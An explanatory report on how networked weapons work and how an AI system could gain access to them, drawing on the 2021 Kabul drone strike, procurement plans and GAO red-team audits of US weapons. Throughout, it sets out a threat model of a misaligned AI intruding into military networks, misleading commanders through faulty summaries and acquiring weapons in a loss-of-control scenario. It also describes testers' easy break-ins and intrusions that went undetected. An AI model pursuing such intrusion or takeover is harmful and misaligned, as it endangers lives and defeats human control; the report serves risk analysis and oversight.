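# Networked weapons and what access to them would give a capable AI

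## What a networked weapon is and how an AI could come to direct one

A networked weapon is a weapon whose aiming, firing, navigation or upkeep depends on computers that exchange data with other computers. A drone that flies on orders sent by satellite is a networked weapon, as is a fighter aircraft that cannot take off until its maintenance software has synchronised with a distant server, but a rifle is not. A weapon's data link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders and sensor data to and from it. Command and control consists of the people, software and links through which commanders see a battle and give orders.

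An artificial intelligence (AI) system could affect such a weapon at many points, most of them far removed from firing it. A single strike illustrates these points.

### One strike, step by step

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation of Kabul, the US military fired a missile from a drone at a white Toyota Corolla, believing the car was about to be used to attack the airport. The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The missile killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children. When U.S. Central Command (2021), the headquarters responsible for the region, admitted the mistake nineteen days later, it gave an almost minute-by-minute account of the day.

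The drones over Kabul were MQ-9 Reapers, propeller aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the basic crew as a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. Neither is on board. A crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, then hands over to a crew in the United States, who fly the rest of the mission by satellite. Current models have a triple-redundant flight control system and a separate computer for the payload, according to the data sheet of the manufacturer, General Atomics.

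The curve of the Earth rules out a direct radio link between the United States and the Middle East, as DW's *US drone war* (2025) explains, so the satellite link goes through a relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. The Intercept's *Germany is the Tell-Tale Heart of America’s Drone War* (2015) reconstructed the route from leaked slides. A pilot's command travels by fibre-optic cable from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada across the Atlantic to Ramstein, then by satellite to the drone. Video returns through Ramstein and then goes to various intelligence and military sites. The slides date from 2012 and show the general arrangement, so the aircraft over Kabul may have used a different route.

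"Kill chain" is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for targets that come up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding means detecting a possible target. In Kabul, this began with intelligence, typically from signals and sometimes from human sources, which pointed to a compound that planners from the Afghan branch of Islamic State were using. Computers collect and store such reports, network links pass them on, and analysts brief officers on them. In the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell (the team in Qatar responsible for disrupting attacks on the evacuation) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some of this intelligence conflicted, but it repeatedly mentioned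 a white Corolla.

Fixing a target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. As many as six Reapers were watching the compound when a white Corolla drove up at 8:52 in the morning. Tracking means keeping sight of the target, and the Americans followed this car for about eight hours. Sensor operators pointed the aircraft's cameras, the satellite link carried the video, and the strike cell compared it with the intelligence. At 11:19 three men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot. At about the same time, a report came in that an Islamic State cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies, but it almost certainly didn't describe any of the men in this car.

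The fourth step, confusingly also called "target", is mostly staff work. Officers in an operations centre choose a weapon, use software and tables to estimate the harm to bystanders, check the plan against the law of war and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, this can take longer than any other step. In Kabul the authority to strike lay with the commander of the strike cell, according to the research website Geographical Imaginations (2023), but Major General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the ground force at the airport, gave the final approval.

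Engaging means sending the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it before acting. At this stage, the computers that matter are the ground control station and those on the aircraft, linked by satellite, and the people are the two crew members. The Corolla pulled into a compound three kilometres from the airport at 4:51 in the afternoon, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

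Assessment of the strike, which relies on the same cameras and links, also went wrong. The strike cell reported two adult men at the scene. It also reported a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had held a bomb, but a propane tank was the more likely cause. The cell noticed a few half-hidden figures moving in the compound only when it reviewed its footage after reports of civilian deaths.

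In the Kabul drone strike, the missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, but they had aimed at it because of a false belief. Nobody had hacked anything. Axios reported in *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) that the Air Force's inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Software can also give a crew a false belief.

Staff plan many strikes three or four days ahead and write them into a daily order for air crews. Once commanders have approved that order, the crew normally has the authority to attack without a general's approval at the last moment. People still check these strikes, but they do so earlier and mostly in an office.

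### What access to a weapon can mean

"Access" covers at least four things: reading a weapon's data, disabling the weapon, misdirecting it and firing it. They differ enormously in difficulty.

Reading is usually the easiest kind of access for an intruder to get. A Reaper's video goes to many places, and the intruder needs a copy from only one of them. Reading also changes nothing, so the crew sees no sign of it.

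Disabling a weapon takes little understanding of how it works, though its owners will notice the interference. Jamming, or drowning out a signal, can be enough. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Russia’s Guarantor Jammer Points to a New Tactical Threat to Starlink-Enabled Drones* describes a Russian system built to jam Ukrainian drones that depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service. Whoever runs the link can cut it off without a jammer. On 5 February 2026, a whitelist cut off every unregistered Starlink terminal in Ukraine and the occupied territories, and DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian front-line communications broke down within hours. The American drone fleet has had a similar dependence. In a 2010 budget request quoted by The Intercept, the Air Force wrote that drone "weapon strikes cannot be supported" without the Ramstein station. The Air Force had good reason to stress its need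 when asking for money, but the leaked slides suggest the same dependence.

For an attacker who has a transmitter but no access to the network, jamming an encrypted signal is often easier than reading it.

Misdirecting a weapon means getting it to go, look or strike where its owners did not intend while they still trust it. One way is spoofing, which replaces a genuine signal with a false one, and another is adding a false entry to a list of targets. This is harder than disabling a radio link with noise, because false data must be in the right form and roughly agree with whatever else the crew can see. Owners can also harden their weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists satellite navigation that resists jamming among the aircraft's recent upgrades. Misdirection may still be easier than these obstacles suggest. In Kabul, the people watching had up to six aircraft and eight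 hours of video, but they kept a false belief because they took each new event as support for it.

Firing is normally the hardest step. An intruder would have to send commands that the aircraft accepted as genuine while it was armed and within range of the chosen target, and would have to find and mark that target while the real crew tried to regain control. Deceiving the crew into firing would be simpler than taking over the controls, but that is a form of misdirection. For a weapon that attacks on its own, there is no distinction between misdirecting it and firing it, because anyone who alters the description of its targets before launch may need to do nothing else.

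### Three ways in

An AI could come to affect weapons by granted access, by intrusion or by influence through people.

Granted access is access to a weapon or its command system that people deliberately give to an AI. For instance, an army might let a program decide which drone in a swarm attacks which vehicle. Militaries already use AI in similar roles. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists seven AI systems for command and control and, based on public data up to 2024, counts four as deployed, including the Pentagon's Project Maven and the Israeli army's Lavender. What such a system can reach depends on what its owners have connected it to, and a program that ranks targets may not be connected to any weapon.

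Intrusion is access gained by breaking into a computer system. An AI might break into a defence contractor's network and from there into the computers that plan a drone unit's flights. Some military systems have an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside, which makes intrusion much harder. An air gap protects less against an AI that the owners have installed inside the system.

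An AI has influence through people when it affects the use of weapons only because people act on its output. Suppose a language model summarizes 60 threat reports for a strike cell and mistakenly merges two of them, and a general relying on the summary approves an attack on the wrong car. The model needs no data link to the missile, and an air gap does not prevent this if an officer carries the summary across it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a test for which military AI needs extra oversight, and a system that only advises on lethal force can qualify.

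The routes lead to different kinds of access. Owners can give an AI all four kinds at once, because they build the connection themselves. An intruder will probably start by reading data and may never get further. Influence through people is mostly limited to misdirection, and a person or an existing weapon still has to fire. Routes can also be combined, as when an intruder plants a false report in a database for analysts to act on.

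### Narrow programs, AI agents and whose aims they serve

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. Many drones do not fit the definition, including the Reapers over Kabul, because people picked the car and ordered the strike. An autonomous weapon does not need modern AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radars using simple and predictable tracking functions. They also report that critics complain the American definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Newer weapons are harder to classify because the same munition may wait for human authorisation on one mission and attack under AI control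 on the next.

The Harpy may attack the wrong radar, but its program cannot choose a different kind of target, break into a computer or write a persuasive message to a military officer. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, and a general-purpose agent could in principle do all of those things if it had the right tools and skills. The agent would not have to run on the weapon, and the weapon would not have to be autonomous. The agent could use a remotely piloted aircraft with no AI on board if it could gain access to the aircraft's controls or contact its crew. A faulty Harpy is dangerous only within about the distance it can fly on its fuel, but the danger from an agent depends on which networks and people it can reach.

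It also matters whose aims the agent serves. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that risks are commonly divided into misuse and misalignment. If a foreign intelligence service tells an agent to break into an air force's network, that is misuse, because the AI is doing what its user wants. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The break-in might look the same to the defenders in both cases, at least at first. But the threat of retaliation may deter a foreign government, which has cities and soldiers to lose, and it is far from clear that any such threat would work on a misaligned AI. However, a misaligned AI would have to acquire weapons and people who obey it, which the foreign government already has.

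Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct what an AI system does. Definitions vary, and Chin and colleagues complain that most authors never define control itself. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. An AI that cut an army's data links could cause this kind of loss even if it never commanded a drone. The first definition is narrower and more useful for asking whether an AI could direct weapons, but Chin and colleagues are right that disruption matters too, because disabling an army's systems can also do harm.

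Most discussion of loss of control is about takeover by a capable, misaligned AI. How much weapons would add to that danger is hard to judge in general, because a cheap quadcopter, an army's command network and a nuclear missile have so little in common. For each, the questions are whether an AI could reach it, by what route, and what people would still have to do before a person or an AI could use it.

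## How weapons came to depend on software and networks, and plans to the 2040s

The Harpy needed only very simple software. Designers have since relied much more on software to aim, fly and maintain weapons, and have linked the weapons to one another and to distant sensors. A weapon can have plenty of software without any outside connection, but the newest American weapons usually have both.

### How much of a weapon is software

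The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States and many of its allies fly. While it was still in development, Dan Crowley, who managed the programme for its maker, Lockheed Martin, predicted that it would have 19 million lines of code, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Line counts are a crude measure of how much an aircraft depends on software, because a few thousand lines may steer it while a million others format maintenance reports.

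Block 4, the Air Force's current round of improvements to the F-35, involves more than 80 upgrades, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Accelerating Fifth Generation Airpower* (2023). A few are new physical parts, but most are software, which runs on a new core processor. Edwards Air Force Base's *AFMC innovation team revolutionizing stealth fighter fleet* describes a trial in which programmers in Utah changed tactical applications for the F-35, and test pilots at Edwards flew with the new version less than 24 hours later. The team had also got the same software to work on different aircraft, which saves effort but means that one error could turn up in more than one fleet.

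The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, covers 104 of them, with a combined price of more than $2.4 trillion, excluding operating costs. GAO says major weapons increasingly resemble cyber-physical systems, in which software uses sensor readings to control motors or pumps.

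Software makes up a small share of what weapons cost. It accounts for about 1.2 per cent of the cost of the MQ-25, a drone that will refuel Navy aircraft in flight, and 5.8 per cent of the cost of a new radar for the B-52 bomber. Several programmes do not track software costs separately. But late software still delays a weapon. The Navy has already used the StormBreaker, a small guided bomb, in combat from its F/A-18 fighters, but the date for the F-35 to carry it has slipped by two years and may slip by two more because of problems with the F-35's software.

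Some military software never enters service. In April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion, the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for GPS satellites, which GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes as "software-centric". The older control system will stay in use with enhancements, but satellites already in orbit cannot make full use of some of their most advanced features.

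### Why armed forces link their weapons

The StormBreaker bomb is an example of a weapon that uses a data link to hit moving targets. A pilot can release it at long range in any weather, and an aircraft or ground station can send it the target's new position while it is in the air. Without these updates, it might arrive where a vehicle used to be. The link also lets one aircraft drop the bomb on a target that a different aircraft sees. The bomb steers by satellite navigation and its own motion sensors, and it picks out the target with radar, infrared and laser sensors.

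Links also save time, because two computers can exchange a position faster than one officer can read it to another over the radio, and the difference grows with the number of weapons involved. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported experts' view that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially if armies used drones in swarms. Pentagon officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Both can be true, because a supervisor with a stop button is in control in some sense, but someone supervising hundreds of drones can't give each target the attention that the Kabul strike cell gave one car.

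Another reason is to keep crews out of danger. An uncrewed aircraft can take risks that would otherwise fall to a pilot, but it needs either a link to someone who gives it orders or enough software on board to operate on its own.

Finally, armed forces want to be able to change weapons after buying them. The Navy's Triton, a large surveillance drone, entered service in 2023, and by early 2026 the programme had delivered more than 20 software updates, about one every two months, to correct faults and add capabilities.

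The Pentagon has also started to plan its purchases around links between weapons. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 proposes managing sets of capabilities that span several weapons instead of managing each weapon separately. According to GAO, the strategy also calls for a faster way to build, test and deliver whole kill chains, ideally within 24 months of a commander's request and with commercial products.

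All of this makes military sense, and I suspect most officers would expect a force that isn't networked to lose.

 The drawback is that a channel for updates can also carry an altered program to every aircraft that installs it.

### What is on order

The US Air Force's main plan for uncrewed combat aircraft is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet that flies beside crewed fighters and extends the reach of their sensors and weapons. Its two designs first flew in August and October 2025. On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force ordered both into production, one from General Atomics and one from the defence company Anduril. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and roughly 1,000 in the long term. The Air Force did not disclose how many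 each company will build or what the contracts are worth.

The funding requested for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is modest so far. For fiscal year 2027 the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy the aircraft, $150 million for advance purchases and about $1.37 billion for research, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). Together, these requests make up less than 0.2 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence proposal reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants almost $1B to buy first CCA drones in 2027* (2026).

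Factory space does not look like the limit either. Anduril finished the first aircraft from its Ohio plant on 27 July after 126 days of work, and AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* reports a planned capacity of up to 150 a year. At full capacity, the plant could build 1,000 aircraft in under seven years. Air Force units are still working out how to load, maintain and operate the test aircraft at Creech Air Force Base.

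The Air Force is buying the software that will fly the CCA separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete for the work over six years, three of them have started, and the Air Force expects to name one main supplier by summer 2027. The government owns the underlying architecture, so it can move a program from one company's aircraft to the other's. The winning program will have granted access to a combat aircraft, since the Air Force will install it to fly one. It doesn't have to resemble a general-purpose AI agent, and the Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. But a common architecture makes it easier to install a more capable program later without buying a new aircraft.

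The Navy's plans are less tidy. Three of its uncrewed programmes in GAO's assessment show how differently it obtains the software.

| Programme | Purpose | Numbers and dates | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-25 Stingray | Refuels aircraft from carriers and reports targets at sea | Three early production aircraft before development testing ends in early 2028 | Boeing is still writing the aircraft's part; security testing ends in October 2028 |
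| Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle | Hunts submarines, strikes targets and does other jobs | Up to 65 vessels for lease by fiscal year 2031 | Commercial products at first; approval of security plans due by January 2028 |
| Orca | Lays mines; an underwater vehicle the size of a railway carriage | One prototype delivered in September 2025, four more due by January 2027 | Boeing's own, developed for an earlier vehicle |

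Orca is an exception because the Navy, to save time, accepted software that Boeing had already written. The Navy had no rights to the data, could not see the code and could not change it without Boeing. It now plans to buy more rights. Until it does, it cannot check for itself what the vehicle's program would do, and an intruder who wanted to alter that program would have more reason to break into Boeing's systems than the Navy's.

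In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous vehicles by 2026. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak noted at the time that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. The stated aim was to keep pace with China, and many other countries were also working on drone swarms. By that November, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed an American-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI.

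### Why decisions made now will last

The Air Force plans to fly its 76 B-52 bombers through the 2050s, about a century after engineers designed them. The Navy expects its new Columbia class of missile submarines to serve through 2084, 55 years after the first boat's estimated delivery in March 2029. Sentinel, the new land-based nuclear missile, should enter service in the early 2030s. GAO gives no retirement date for it, but the Air Force is replacing the launch infrastructure and command system along with the missile, which suggests it plans to keep Sentinel for a long time.

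Software in these weapons will change many times before the hulls and airframes wear out, but some of today's code may still be in use by then. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quotes the saying that "unlike hardware, software never dies", and explains that maintaining software consists largely of adding functions and fixing faults in existing code. The builders of the Columbia submarines, for instance, are refining programs from the older Virginia class, so a sailor in the 2070s may well depend on code first written before the boat was built.

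Electronics go out of date faster than the weapons that use them. Seven of the MQ-25's components had become obsolete before the production-standard aircraft first flew in April 2026, and the programme had dealt with two of them by the time of GAO's review. StormBreaker's makers had to redesign some of the bomb's electronics for the same reason, and they now rate fitting the new parts as a high risk to the production schedule.

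The choices that last longest are therefore about structure: which computers connect to which, who holds the rights to the code, and whether one faulty part can affect the rest. Changing these later means taking weapons out of service, and sometimes certifying them again. Security is also hard to change later. GAO warns that late testing leaves little time or money to fix a weakness before a weapon is in use, and programmes keep testing late. The B-52 programme, which is adding new engines, cockpit displays and software, plans to run two key security tests only after production has started. Of 19 programmes on a faster purchasing route, four had completed the recommended security assessments before moving on, or planned to. Fewer large conventional programmes did theirs on time than the year before.

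Sentinel's programmers have written about 18 per cent of its code and have added little since late 2024, because the team went back to work out what the software must do. The programme has no approved cybersecurity strategy. This is worrying for a nuclear missile, but unlike with the B-52, there is still time to build security in, because most of the code is unwritten.

These figures come largely from the programmes' own answers to a questionnaire, and a missed test does not prove that a weapon is weak. Some weapons also have no network connection, which some programmes gave as their reason for having no plan for "zero trust", the principle that a network should verify every user and device wherever they are.

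### What could speed the trend up or slow it down

Cost gives militaries a reason to rely more on software. If cheap drones can do a job that now needs an expensive crewed aircraft, a military can buy more of them and afford to lose some. A shortage of pilots or sailors would be another reason.

One response to jamming is to use signals that resist it. StormBreakers delivered from 2028 should have receivers for an encrypted military GPS signal that is harder to jam. Another response is to build weapons that can continue without their data link, as some drone makers have done in Ukraine. These weapons need more software on board and rely less on a network during flight. An intruder on the data link could no longer redirect such a weapon, but its program and target descriptions would still have to be loaded before launch, so an attacker would instead target the computers that prepare it.

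However, the Pentagon's major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, and GAO warns that new weapons risk being obsolete before they reach the field. Staff cuts could slow them further. Of 48 programmes GAO asked, 40 reported workforce problems, and one office had lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of those who left. But these delays do not keep the armed forces offline. When a new aircraft is late, the old one stays in service and often gets a new radar or new software.

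A serious security failure could slow the networking of weapons more abruptly, particularly if it grounded a fleet or killed friendly troops. A treaty could also slow it, but only in part, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover remotely piloted aircraft, maintenance software, or guided bombs with data links, which make up much of the network that an intruder could use.

Earlier official plans suggest caution in predicting how fast uncrewed weapons will arrive. The Navy began Orca in fiscal year 2017 to meet what it called an emerging need for laying mines, and received the first prototype in September 2025, after about five years of delays. The main trouble was finding materials and building the pressure vessels, rather than the software. The Navy also planned a separate class of large uncrewed ships, but dropped it when prototypes of the medium-sized vessel proved more useful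 than expected. Planners were right about the general move toward uncrewed vessels, but wrong about the date in one case and the type of ship in the other.

The F-35 is a similar warning about software. When Crowley forecast 19 million lines of code, he also said that the software was on track and that the Pentagon's pessimistic cost analysts would soon agree. The original development programme ended in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over the first plan, for many reasons besides software.

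Forecasts about autonomy are harder to check because they depend on how it is defined. In 2023 Bajak found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. It already had them if the definition is broad enough to include naval mines, but a narrow definition excludes the semi-autonomous CCA.

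Procurement timelines are a better guide to the weapons of the 2040s than predictions about future war. A major programme that starts in 2026 and takes the average time will deliver its first usable weapons in 2038. Most of the large American weapons of the 2040s are therefore already in service, in production or in design, and nearly all of them will depend on software. How many weapons will be uncrewed is much less certain. The CCA fleet could reach 1,000 aircraft by then if Congress keeps funding it, but cheap drones have shorter design cycles, so plans made for them in 2026 are a poor guide to 2045.

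## American weapons attacked by the Pentagon's own test teams

The US Department of Defense employs teams of government specialists, called test teams or red teams, to attack its own weapons and find their weaknesses. The teams usually work on weapons in the later stages of development, when the makers can still fix the problems.

Most of the test teams' findings are secret. The fullest public account is probably *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the Senate Armed Services Committee. At the time, the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on developing its major weapons. The auditors read reports of security tests from 2012 to 2017, covering at least one programme from each service and several types of weapon. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme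 offices, each of which manages the purchase of a particular weapon.

GAO reported that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical weaknesses, meaning flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. (An operational test puts a weapon through realistic missions with the kind of people who will use it.) GAO gave no more precise figure, and its finding covers only the weapons that had been tested. The Pentagon's test office had reached much the same conclusion in its annual report for 2017.

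### What the teams managed to do

One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software and kept the default password, which the teams looked up on the internet. GAO rates the teams' tools and techniques as "nascent to moderate", on a scale that goes up to "advanced".

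Once inside, teams could often move through the rest of the system. One team took over the operators' terminals, saw their screens in real time, disrupted the system and watched how the operators reacted. Another made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. In some systems, a simple scan shut parts down, and in one case the testers had to stop for safety reasons.

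A test official told the auditors that break-in times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on an attack and wouldn't care whether guessing a password took hours or days. That is fair, but a password guessed in nine seconds was probably chosen with little effort.

Some programmes did better. One system kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or people with physical access, such as a visitor on a tour of a ship. An AI breaking in over a network would be a remote attacker, so it would need a person's help to get into a system like that.

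The weapons and their operators were arguably worse at detecting intruders than at keeping them out, and an undetected intruder has time to learn how a weapon works. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". One weapon's intrusion alarm detected the attack, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a different system, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In several tests the system's logs recorded the intrusion, but nobody read them. Noticing an attack did not always help. One team easily got round the operators' countermeasures, and in another test the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

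Programmes were also slow to repair flaws they already knew about. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the test team used the uncorrected ones to take control again. Programme officials said they had found a solution but for some reason had not put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. Another team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified. GAO does not give a repair rate for weapons in general.

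### What "full control" covers

To keep the report unclassified, GAO left out the names of the weapons and was vague about some details. It also uses "weapon system" broadly, to include radios and satellites as well as aircraft, ships and combat vehicles. So the system that two people took control of within a day may have been a missile launcher or a communications set.

In the published examples, test teams often read data, such as the 100 gigabytes, or disabled systems, as in the reboot. Some examples come close to misdirection, since a team that can change a system's data, or what its operators can do at their terminals, could presumably mislead those operators. No team in these examples fired a weapon or picked its target. GAO lists missile targeting among the functions an attacker might affect because they depend on software, but it presents this as a possibility, not a test result.

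The reason for this gap is unclear. Teams may have tried to fire weapons and failed, or succeeded and the results are secret. They may also never have tried, because it would be dangerous and a team can prove a weakness without it. The audit is strong evidence that intruders could have disrupted many American weapons, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could have used them.

The findings also describe each weapon only as it was when tested. A programme may have fixed a flaw before the weapon entered service, although the case in which only 1 of 20 flaws had been fixed is a reason not to assume so.

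### Whether the tests were realistic

Many programme officials told the auditors that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a security assessment. As evidence, they listed the security controls they had installed, but test teams had routinely defeated such controls because programmes had set them up badly.

Officials whose weapons had done poorly argued more persuasively that the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, and that some testers had asked for design details. They considered an assessment unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to point out the problem areas.

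Test organisations and NSA officials rejected this. An enemy does not have to finish in a few weeks on a limited budget, they said, and testers get the extra information so that a short test can imitate a moderate or advanced attacker. This is a good answer where the attacker is a rich and patient state, particularly since spies have repeatedly stolen information from defence contractors. It is weaker for other attackers. A team that starts with access skips a step that may be the hardest one for an outsider, especially if the weapon has an air gap. (Air gaps are not perfect, since an infected USB stick or disc can cross them.)

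Other restrictions limited what the tests could find. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, so teams looked for the easiest way in and did not explore others. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines and fire suppression. One weapon depended on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. GAO concluded that the weaknesses the Pentagon knows about are probably a fraction of the total. The tests may well exaggerate how easily an outsider could get into a particular weapon, but they almost certainly undercount the ways in.

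### Why the weapons were so weak

The National Research Council warned of the risks of linking computers to physical machinery in 1991, and in 1996 GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems. Yet until around 2014 the Pentagon mostly protected its networks and office systems, such as accounting, and paid little attention to its weapons. Its main policy on what a weapon must be able to do did not require protection against cyber attack. Some programme offices then tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had no security requirement to meet.

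GAO thinks the Pentagon probably has a whole generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to security. These weapons can also endanger newer ones. If a well-protected aircraft receives its targets from a poorly protected older system, an attacker can interfere with the aircraft's mission by attacking the older system.

Weapons sometimes share networks with logistics, personnel and other business systems, and some networks extend to defence contractors. Many officials said that this sharing put weapons at risk. A weapon with no internet connection of its own may still depend on a system that has one, such as an electrical system. GAO compares this to the 2013 theft of 41 million customers' data from Target, an American retail chain. The thieves got in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor, and reached the payment system because it shared a network with a less sensitive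 system. In 2025, an Army memo raised security concerns about the Army's new command network.

Repairs are slow partly for good reasons. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days of their release, but testing an update fully could take months, and a bad update to an aircraft or a missile could be catastrophic. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places, so they may operate for long periods with known flaws.

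Secrecy makes all of this harder. The Pentagon typically classifies weaknesses in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher. Officials who assessed weapons across the department were not allowed to tell one programme about specific flaws in another. Staff on one heavily connected weapon said it was only as secure as the weakest system connected to it, but they could not find out how weak those systems were. If an enemy attacked a weapon's computers, the intelligence agencies would not give the programme office details of the attack. Some of the people who operate and defend these systems lack the clearance to read about the threats to them. Experts told GAO that, as a result, designers can repeat mistakes that others have already found.

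A description of a flaw in a working missile is very useful to an enemy, but keeping the flaw secret may mean the next missile has it too, which helps any enemy who finds it independently.

The Pentagon struggled to keep its testers, who tended to leave for private companies once they had some experience. A 2014 study by the research organisation RAND found that the best specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above government pay.

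### More testing, but uneven progress

By the time of the audit, the Pentagon had begun to change its rules, issuing or revising at least 15 policies and guides from 2014. A law passed in 2015 required it to evaluate the weaknesses of every weapon system by the end of 2019. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the programmes it examined had carried out or planned more security testing during development than earlier ones.

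It also found that in three of five programmes, the contract had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded it. Contractors have to deliver only what their contract specifies, and the Pentagon's guidance warned, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." Only the Air Force then had service-wide guidance on writing such requirements into contracts. The Army published its own in March 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028. That would be about seven and a half years after GAO recommended it.

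The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), provides the best recent evidence on whether weapons have become more secure. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged the survivability of 12 systems, roughly their ability to keep working under attack. It rated six as survivable, two as partially survivable and four as not, and the failures were mainly due to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, the office had rated 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, as survivable.

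Twelve systems are too few to establish that the share of survivable systems rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Even if the underlying rate were still 30 per cent, a batch of 12 would contain six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The office also assesses different weapons each year, and survivability includes threats other than hacking. In fiscal 2025, cyber testers still could not test certain networks and subsystems. DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of the "software factories" where programmers build updates.

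### The F-35

The F-35 is one of the few weapons whose cyber testing is publicly reported by name. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of the same annual report, testers planned nine cyber tests of the aircraft and its supporting systems for fiscal 2025 but held three, mainly because the team responsible had lost many of its staff. The programme's funding priorities also limited opportunities for testing. The office planned to hold the other six tests in fiscal 2026.

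The testers also lacked a suitable aircraft, although the American armed forces had received 812 F-35s by September 2025. They had access only to permanently grounded ones that programmers were using to develop software, and a realistic attack might have disrupted that work. The programme set aside a retired test aircraft for them, but the transfer was late, and DOT&E expected the aircraft to be ready around the end of 2025.

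The programme had fixed many of its known cyber deficiencies, but the fiscal 2025 tests found more. The programme is replacing ALIS, the computer system that tracks the aircraft's maintenance, with a new one called ODIN. DOT&E has recommended every year since its fiscal 2022 report that engineers confirm fixes to ALIS work before they move its software to ODIN, presumably to avoid carrying old weaknesses into the new system.

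The chapter also reports that F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart their mission systems in flight. ALIS cannot record these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. This could matter for security, because if nobody knows how often the systems fail on their own, people who maintain the F-35 could mistake a deliberately caused restart for an ordinary failure. Operators in the 2018 audit made a similar mistake when they took a test team's reboot for one of their system's usual crashes. There is no indication that anyone has deliberately caused a restart on an F-35.

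### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. He said the changes would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time.

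GAO reported on the consequences in June 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO found that the test office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but the number of programmes it oversaw had fallen from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cuts, but the test office itself counted 173 systems on 30 September 2025, which supports Military Times' account. Some programmes left the list because they were cancelled, merged or had finished testing. Others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

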